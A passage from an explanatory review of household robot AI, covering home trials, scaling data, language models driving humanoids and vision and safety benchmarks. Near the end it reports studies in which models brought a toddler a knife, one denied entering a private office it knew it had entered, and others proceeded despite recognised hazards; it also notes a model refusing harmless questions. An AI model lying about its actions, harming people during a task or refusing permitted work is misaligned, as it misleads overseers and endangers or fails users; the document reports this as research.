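|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Picking it up | 25% | 16% | 13% |

After the second clean-up, the robot succeeded in 82.4% of attempts, a gain of 24 percentage points. Less clutter does not account for the whole gain, because the researchers had also excluded objects that were too large, slippery or transparent for the robot.

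Over all three rounds, the most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong object from the map, which happened in 9.3% of attempts. Difficult grasp poses caused failure in 8.0% of attempts and hardware problems in 7.5%. The wording of a request could determine whether the robot found the right object. It failed to find an "orange soda can" but found the same can when asked for a "metallic golden beverage can". Grasps failed on transparent objects, which gave poor depth readings, and on flat ones such as books, which are hard to lift from a surface with two fingers. Better vision would not have prevented some failures, because the arm can lift only 1 kilogram and the small wheels sometimes got stuck between carpet and floor.

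The map also never changes after the phone scan. If someone carries the bottle to another room, the robot will still drive to the old place.

The robot did not check that each stage had worked before starting the next, so errors accumulated. If finding, grasping and delivering an object each succeed 84% of the time, all three succeed in 0.84³, or 59%, of attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest two fixes that do not require better models. The robot could ask the user to confirm that it has found the right object, and it could detect a failed grasp and try again.

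### π0.5 and the number of training homes

π0.5, which the last section described in altered tabletop scenes, replaces most of this chain with a single trained model. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, regards unfamiliar settings as the main problem in robotics. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post about the model, the company describes working out how to do even a simple task in a new place as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

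Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on a mix of data that included recordings from other robots, material from the web, verbal instructions and examples of choosing the next subtask. A mobile robot running the model then did 10- to 15-minute cleaning jobs in the kitchens and bedrooms of homes that were not in its training data.

Researchers also varied the number of homes in π0.5's training data and compared the results with those of a model trained directly in the test homes. This comparison helps separate failures caused by an unfamiliar home from those with other causes. If the model trained in the test homes fails just as often, unfamiliarity is not the cause. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that π0.5 came close to the locally trained model's performance after training on data from about 104 homes.

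For these tasks, training on data from about a hundred other homes worked nearly as well as training on the test home itself. The waste detectors did much worse with five other datasets. But a robot that nearly matches a locally trained model can still be unreliable, because that model makes mistakes too. Rivière and Denain note that π0.5 often needed more than one try.

Its successor, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain do not say whether these rates come from new homes, so the results are better evidence of how well the robot folds than of how well it adapts.

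### More places or more demonstrations?

A team that can afford 10,000 demonstrations could record 1,000 in each of ten homes or ten in each of 1,000. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments that bear on this choice. The researchers varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations in the training data, then tested the policies with new objects in new environments. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law, as the error of the ImageNet classifiers did:

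shortfall = β · nᵅ.

Here n is the number of training pairs, each of one environment and one object, and β and the negative exponent α are fitted to the results. When the researchers kept the environments and objects fixed and only added demonstrations, they found no clear power law. So beyond some point, a demonstration in a new place with a new object helps more than another in the same place.

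For one task, arranging a computer mouse, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the shortfall from a perfect score should be at most 1 with a single pair. A curve that falls from 1 at one pair to 0.01 at 1,191 pairs has an exponent of about −0.65. This is the steepest the curve should be, because one that starts lower is shallower. At −0.65, halving the shortfall takes about three times as many pairs, and going from a score of 0.95 to 0.99 takes about twelve times as many. With a shallower curve, both would take more.

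The prediction is an extrapolation from six data points and assumes that the shortfall will eventually reach zero. The researchers acknowledge that some errors may remain however much data they add, but six points were too few to estimate how many.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure collected data in far more places by recording people instead of robots. Its dataset, Index, comes from an app where people upload videos of themselves. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people in more than 100 countries had downloaded the app, and contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos. By September 2026, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, according to Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

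Figure first trained Helix 2.5 from random parameters on Index alone. It then fine-tuned three copies, one each for collecting toys, folding towels and making beds, using demonstrations from places other than the 30 test homes. It used the same three copies in every home. "Zero-shot" therefore means that the homes and objects were new to the model, although it had been trained on the chores.

Park (박정환, 2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, reports the test rules and results from Figure's own write-up. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding in advance, and used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the beds. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel,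 and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

To measure the effect of Index, Figure trained a second set of policies with the same design and fine-tuning data but without Index.

| Chore | Needed for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
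| Collecting toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | – | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower overall rate as 9%, as do news reports such as Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), but the rate calculated from the counts is 8.3%.

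The comparison is strong evidence that watching people helps a robot in new homes, but weaker evidence that Index is better than other kinds of pre-training, because the other policy had no pre-training. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model.

Figure did compare the new model with Helix 02, which had learned the same chores from data collected where it would be tested. ifanr (爱范儿, 2026), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in 30 new homes, with half as much adaptation data. This comparison resembles the π0.5 one but is less clean, because the two Helix models also had different pre-training. If the result holds, many of the 183 failures were not caused by unfamiliar surroundings, since the robot would have made a similar number of mistakes in a home it knew.

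Each chore made up at most 1.9% of the Index data, so no single chore dominated pre-training. But if the model had trained on 16 million videos, as many as 300,000 could still have shown people doing any one of these chores.

The trial covered only part of what a household robot would face. All the homes were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the chores involved no breakable objects or appliances. GeekPark (极客公园, 2026), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, comments that the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. The success counts also do not separate cases where the robot failed to see a toy from cases where it saw the toy but dropped it, as OK-Robot's breakdown does.

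ifanr describes the evaluation as blind, which presumably means that the people scoring a trial did not know which policy was running. That would protect the comparison between policies, but Figure still chose the homes, the chores and the rules. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes, so outsiders can at least watch the robot work. Tencent Tech's detailed account mentions no test by anyone independent.

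### A 20-step chore at 95% per step

Suppose clearing a table takes 20 steps, such as picking up a cup or opening a cupboard, and the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 95%. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole chore with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The same robot would score 95% if the test scored each step separately and 36% if it counted only completed chores. The robot would have to succeed at 99.5% of steps to finish 90% of chores.

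Figure's result for toys shows the same effect. If the robot had the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the whole set would mean about 94% per toy, since 0.94¹⁴ is roughly 0.4. This is only a rough guide because real failures are not independent, and a robot that cannot see well in a dim room will probably miss several toys there. Still, a robot that leaves one toy on the floor in most trials is much closer to being useful than a 60% failure rate would lead one to expect.

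Retrying failed steps helps a great deal. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more try with the same odds, it succeeds at 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of steps and finishes 95% of chores. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes 59%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on vision, because the robot has to see, for example, that the cup is still on the table. Helix 2.5 can do some of this, and Tencent Tech describes it stepping back, changing its stance or walking round the bed after a poor attempt. Retrying doesn't help if the first attempt did damage that the robot can't undo, such as breaking the cup.

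### Higher scores at known sites

Robots do much better in places that people have arranged for them. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. At 99.9% per step, a robot would finish 98% of 20-step chores. They also report that a DYNA Robotics laundry robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. In three months of commercial work, DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels, and 99% passed the quality check.

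Figure has also reported a higher score for a humanoid in a more limited setting. In a one-hour uncut video that Rivière and Denain describe, the robot sorted packages on a conveyor belt with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Helix 2.5 scored 39 points lower in unfamiliar homes, but the tasks differed as well as the places, so the gap does not show how much the unfamiliar surroundings lowered the score. The home tasks included spreading a duvet, and Figure counted a whole set of toys or towels as one attempt.

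A robot's success rate can vary greatly with the task alone. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2, a family of robot-control models. One humanoid succeeded in 76.3% of attempts at picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. Another version of the robot, with different hands, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

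Rivière and Denain reviewed published evidence and did not run the robots themselves. They rated six household jobs by how close they were to real use:

| Job | Rating, February 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Little evidence on new types of clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job |
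| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills; no test on new plants or in new places |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot closes the bag |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No robot has cooked complete recipes |

They found good evidence of transfer to new homes only for laundry and tidying, the two jobs with the highest ratings. Helix 2.5 came seven months later and strengthens the evidence for those two jobs, but adds none for kitchens, where a robot has to handle differences in the state of objects as well as their appearance. For example, a nearly full dishwasher needs different movements from an empty one, and dried food needs more scrubbing than fresh food.

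Some weaknesses matter less in homes than in factories. Household robots are two to ten times slower than people, but this matters little if they work while the owner is out. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. But people buy new pans and move the sofa, whereas a factory can keep its layout fixed, and few owners would want to retrain a robot after each change.

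### Will broader data be enough?

Figure expects more human data and computing power to solve most of the remaining problems. Apart from the results in the homes, its main evidence is a scaling experiment. The company trained four models of the same size, each on twice as much Index data as the one before, and fine-tuned them in the same way. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. From the first three models, Figure predicted the error of the fourth to within 0.54% of the full range.

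This shows that more data of this kind still helps, but not how many more beds the robot will make, because a model can predict demonstrated movements slightly better and still fail at the same difficult moment. The eightfold range is also narrow. If success follows a power law like the one for arranging a mouse, the last few percentage points of reliability will need far more data than the first few.

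Other groups are also trying broader training data. *RDT2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a policy trained on over 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld device in varied surroundings. The aim was to avoid retraining for each new home, object or robot arm.

Nikolai Ensslen, one of the critics GeekPark quotes, is a former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid robots. He said that a 44% failure rate proves that imitation learning does not generalise. The failure rate alone does not prove this. Index raised success by 48 points in the same homes, so the robot was clearly using something it had learned elsewhere. And if Helix 02 failed about as often at a site it had trained on, the failures reflect how hard the chores are more than how new the homes were.

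Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, argued that to be useful, a robot must be reliable as well as able to generalise. A robot that works near children, pets and glassware has to be right nearly every time, and nobody has published a success rate close to 99% for long chores in unfamiliar homes. Sunday reports that its own model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Figure's robot succeeded 62% of the time with towels, but GeekPark warns against comparing the two results directly, because Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them in a basket. At Sunday's rate, a robot would still fold four garments in a row 96% of the time. The remaining difference could come from the homes, the robot's body or the basket, and only a shared test could separate these causes.

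People who expect robots to keep needing local setup can also point to the separate training that each chore still requires. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says that progress was much faster than he had expected, but explains that someone first steers the robot through each task hundreds of times. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of these challenges and that its robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average.

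Those demonstrations teach a task, though, and the developer can record them once and use them for all customers. Recording demonstrations in each customer's home would be far more expensive. Results from π0.5 and Helix 2.5 suggest that robots largely don't need these for tidying, laundry and making beds, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they need them for using appliances and cooking.

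Setting up a robot in a new home can also involve much less than retraining. OK-Robot's phone scan took under a minute. Clearing clutter, using clearer names and leaving out unsuitable objects together raised its success rate by 24 percentage points without any change to its models. Owners could show a robot where the towels go, or keep glass out of its reach. A company could find out whether more is needed by testing one policy in 30 new homes, giving it an hour of demonstrations in each, and testing it again. If the success rate rose only from 56% to 60%, that would be a reason to collect broader data and make the robot better at the chores themselves. If it rose to 90%, an hour of training when a robot is delivered would be worthwhile.

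## General-purpose models as the eyes of a robot

OK-Robot needed a person to film each home with a phone, and Helix 2.5 needed demonstrations of each chore. A general-purpose vision-language model (VLM), the kind people use as a chatbot, might need neither. Engineers can connect the model to a robot and ask it what the robot should do next.

### How a chatbot runs a humanoid

Such systems usually work in a loop:

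1. Software sends the model the task, the latest camera images, any notes or map from earlier, and a list of skills the robot can perform.
2. The model replies with a skill and a target, such as "pick" and a point on a milk carton in the image.
3. The robot's control software carries out the skill, including the balance, walking and finger movements.
4. The software sends back new images and reports whether the skill worked. The model updates its notes and chooses again.

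Models have done badly without the ready-made skills in step 3. In July 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

The model's performance also depends on feedback and on notes from earlier steps. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes RoboColiseum, a simulated contest for robot-control models. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. When they removed the record of earlier steps, the robot put a block in a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same attempt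 to place it.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) used this kind of loop to run a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a kitchen it had not seen before. The researchers told the robot to explore, and the VLM, GPT Astra, chose where to go and look. The robot collected video, depth images and laser scans along the way. Astra used these to build a 3D copy of the kitchen in a simulator, which served as the robot's map. The robot could navigate, pick things up, put them down and open drawers.

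The Stanford and Caltech team then gave the robot two jobs in a kitchen it had no training data from. In one, it gathered coffee bags on the island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, which was out of sight in a drawer. The robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton.

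Videos show the robot completing two jobs, but they don't give a success rate to compare with those of OK-Robot and Helix 2.5. Their playback speeds give some idea of how fast the robot works. The clip of it taking an object out of a drawer plays at 4 to 14 times real speed, while the clips of simpler skills play at 1.25 times.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports success rates for a simulated G1 humanoid. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

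| Task | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows the checkmate, with the hand open |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on the cart |
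| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml through the dripper, at most 5% spilled |
| Watering plants | At least 60 ml in every pot, at most 20% spilled |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model succeeded in every navigation episode, and Astra did the same on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the machine. On the other five tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes. The dishwasher was nearly as hard as the laundry, and all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes.

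The model got its perfect scores in rooms it had not seen, so an unfamiliar room was not enough to make it fail. The objects it had to handle made a much bigger difference. But all the rooms came from the simulator the model had practised in, so a real kitchen would be a larger change.

RoboColiseum found a similar split. General-purpose models beat robot-specific policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised policy on tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

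### Glare, glass and piles of objects

Poor images make these models worse at controlling robots. In RoboColiseum, adding noise to the images or obstructing the lens lowered the scores of all four general-purpose models, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell the most. To compare a wider range of visual problems, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tested 16 VLMs on 7,183 questions about difficult pictures of the sort a robot might take. They treat a picture as the product of four things:

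image = F(material, viewpoint, lighting, geometry).

Each can hide what the model needs even though the scene still contains it. For some questions, the model had to mark an object or a free spot. Others were multiple-choice questions about positions, the state of an object or what to do next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best model and for GPT-5.5.

| Factor | Difficulty | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.5 |
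|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Object blends into the background | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Material | Transparent object | 60.7 | 39.1 |
| Material | Misleading reflections | 45.3 | 31.1 |
| Viewpoint | Object partly outside the picture | 73.2 | 62.8 |
| Viewpoint | Unusual camera angle | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| Lighting | Glare in one area | 71.0 | 65.9 |
| Lighting | Whole scene too dark | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| Geometry | Object partly hidden | 69.1 | 58.3 |
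| Geometry | Bent or folded object | 38.0 | 26.9 |
| Geometry | Stacked objects | 27.1 | 21.8 |

Difficult geometry hurt performance most when a model had to locate something or judge how objects were arranged. Material and lighting more often affected recognition of an object or its state, such as whether a drawer is open. In planning, by contrast, several models coped with difficult geometry but did worse with difficult materials or viewpoints. The planning scores need some caution, though, because one version of Qwen3-VL got 99.8% of the questions right while two smaller versions got 54% and 64%. A gap that large suggests that a model can answer many of these questions without close visual inspection.

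The marking questions may also make models look worse than they are. The main score counts a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.95, so a box 100 pixels wide fails if it is 3 pixels off to one side. GPT-5.5 got 15.0% of boxes right under this rule and 80.3% at an IoU of 0.5. Categories with many box questions will have low scores for this reason alone. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room for reasoning and may have held back the commercial models.

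A cleaner comparison uses the same question before and after an image editor added a difficulty to the picture. The accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models fell from 51.0% to 35.5%, and that of the newer Qwen3.6 models from 64.3% to 40.1%. Qwen3.6 lost more points but was still more accurate on the altered pictures. Two other families hardly changed, but they had started at only 10% and 12%, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

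Software can try to repair a bad picture before a model interprets it. Wu and colleagues used the smallest Qwen3-VL model to identify the main difficulty, such as darkness. An image editor then corrected it, such as by brightening the scene, and the model answered using the original and edited pictures. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0% without new training, but the next larger Qwen3-VL scored 49.7% without repairs. The editing took about 150 hours of GPU time, three times as long as testing all 14 open models. An editor can also change a detail that matters. If it fills in a dark corner with a plausible table edge, the robot may try to put a cup down where there is no table, so the researchers warn against using repairs in place of safety checks.

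### Right once and right every time

Those models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones see better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. Every model answered each question six times.

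Suppose a model gets a question right in five of its six tries. Its ordinary score on that question is 5/6, or 83%. Kelly and colleagues estimate how often it would be right four times in a row by counting the ways to pick four of the six tries. There are 15, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong answer, so the consistency score is 5/15, or 33%. A family's score is the product of the consistency scores of its four versions, so this family gets 33% even if the model never misses the other three.

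| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Whole family right every time | The same, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

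Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when it has to be right every time. About 4 points of that come from refusals to answer harmless questions.

Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31%, and miscounting for 23%. A separate model assigned these causes, and a second model doing the same task put the visual share at 72%. Pictures are over-represented, since 58% of the questions include one. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary pictures.

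When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If a model misreads a picture, it reasons from the wrong facts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested current models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and also found consistent weaknesses.

The large benefit from retrying in the last section depends on the second attempt having the same odds as the first. But Astra gained only 0.1 points from having four tries, so it was mostly making the same mistakes again. Asking a different model may not help either. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the models had little trouble with the other three. A robot could, however, move its camera and take a different picture, which the test did not allow.

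One person working alone got 90.8% of the original versions of the questions right, less than the best models, and the reviewers attributed all the misses to human error. But across the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rules, the reverse of the models. A robot's owner may therefore trust it most on visual questions, where it is most likely to be wrong.

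### The knife and the private office

A robot can also see a scene correctly and still do the wrong thing. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. They described each scenario in text and asked the model what it would do, then put the model in control of a simulated robot in the same situation. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text but did much worse as robots, and the researchers say the models often failed to understand their surroundings.

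In one scenario, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The count does not show how often the model failed to recognise the knife or the child, and how often it recognised both and brought the knife anyway. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Better vision would not have fixed this, because the model had enough information to answer honestly.

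The researchers work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes these models. They designed the scenarios to bring out failures and caution that the rates do not reflect what would happen in real homes. The gap between the text and robot results is more useful than the rates themselves, because the same models produced both sets of results.

Two other benchmarks show the same gap. *SayDo* (2026) presents eleven tasks, each with a hidden hazard. Each task comes in six forms, ranging from a chat question to full control of a simulated robot, and every form gives the model the same information about the hazard. In one task, the robot has to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. How safely a model answered in chat did not predict how safely it controlled the robot.

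*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) put vision-language models in control of a robot in 91 hazardous household scenes and also asked them about the risks. Most of the models recognised the risk when asked, but few refused when they were controlling the robot. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. It seems to have failed to check for danger in these runs, though it may have noticed something without mentioning it. In the rest, it mentioned the hazard or the victim and went ahead anyway. The simulator doesn't model fire or breakage, so the benchmark counts a run as harmful when objects end up in a dangerous arrangement. Human annotators agreed with that judgement in 98 of 100 cases.

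These failures need different repairs. A better camera or a second viewpoint may help a model that mistakes a knife for a spoon. A model that doesn't check for people and hazards needs a prompt to do so before each action. Neither repair will stop a model that detects a toddler and still hands over the knife, so the robot also needs limits that the model cannot override.

### What is left to label

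HomeBody needed no labelled pictures of its kitchen, whereas the detectors in the waste-sorting tests needed about a hundred from each new place. General-purpose models can also find many specialised objects by name, as their recent detection scores show. Written instructions can replace some labels too. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. Staff at a waste plant might similarly explain to a model what they mean by "reject".

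Some of the training may have moved to the companies that make the models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models on coding and on robot control. Models that were better at coding were usually better at robot control too, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did far better with robots than their coding scores predicted. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, believes that these companies now fine-tune their models for robots, though it has no direct evidence. If it is right, these models' results are weaker evidence of how far general training alone can go.

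Somebody also has to build the skills, and how a model uses them affects how well it performs. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot in fixed setups. When Astra used text descriptions to choose among ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test. When it used camera images to guide the arms, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

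Testing still takes human work. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 original questions. They dropped 64 families because too many people got the original wrong, and another 115 because of faults such as ambiguous wording. A robot's owner faces a similar task on a smaller scale. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, someone has to check about 300 runs and find no failures, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the robot moves to a different kind of building, those results may no longer apply.

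### Minutes and dollars

On the hardest tasks of a benchmark that uses real robots, Playground reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September 2026, the model will complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, which would lower the cost per completed task to about $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster forecast is based on less than three months of results.

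Toropov's simpler jobs cost about $5 each. At ten jobs a day, a household robot would cost about $18,000 a year in these charges, nearly as much as the $20,000 robot that Rivière and Denain think would have a large market. At that price, it makes sense to call the large model only when the robot has to interpret an unfamiliar scene or decide what to do next, and to leave routine work to a small detector or a robot-specific policy.

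Even if the models were cheaper, they would still have to respond faster. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, attributes the long gaps between commands to the models' slow reasoning and to limited internet speeds. A robot can stand still while the model selects a drawer to open. But a cup that slips from its fingers falls a metre in under half a second, so the grasping skill has to detect the slip and tighten the grip without waiting for the model.
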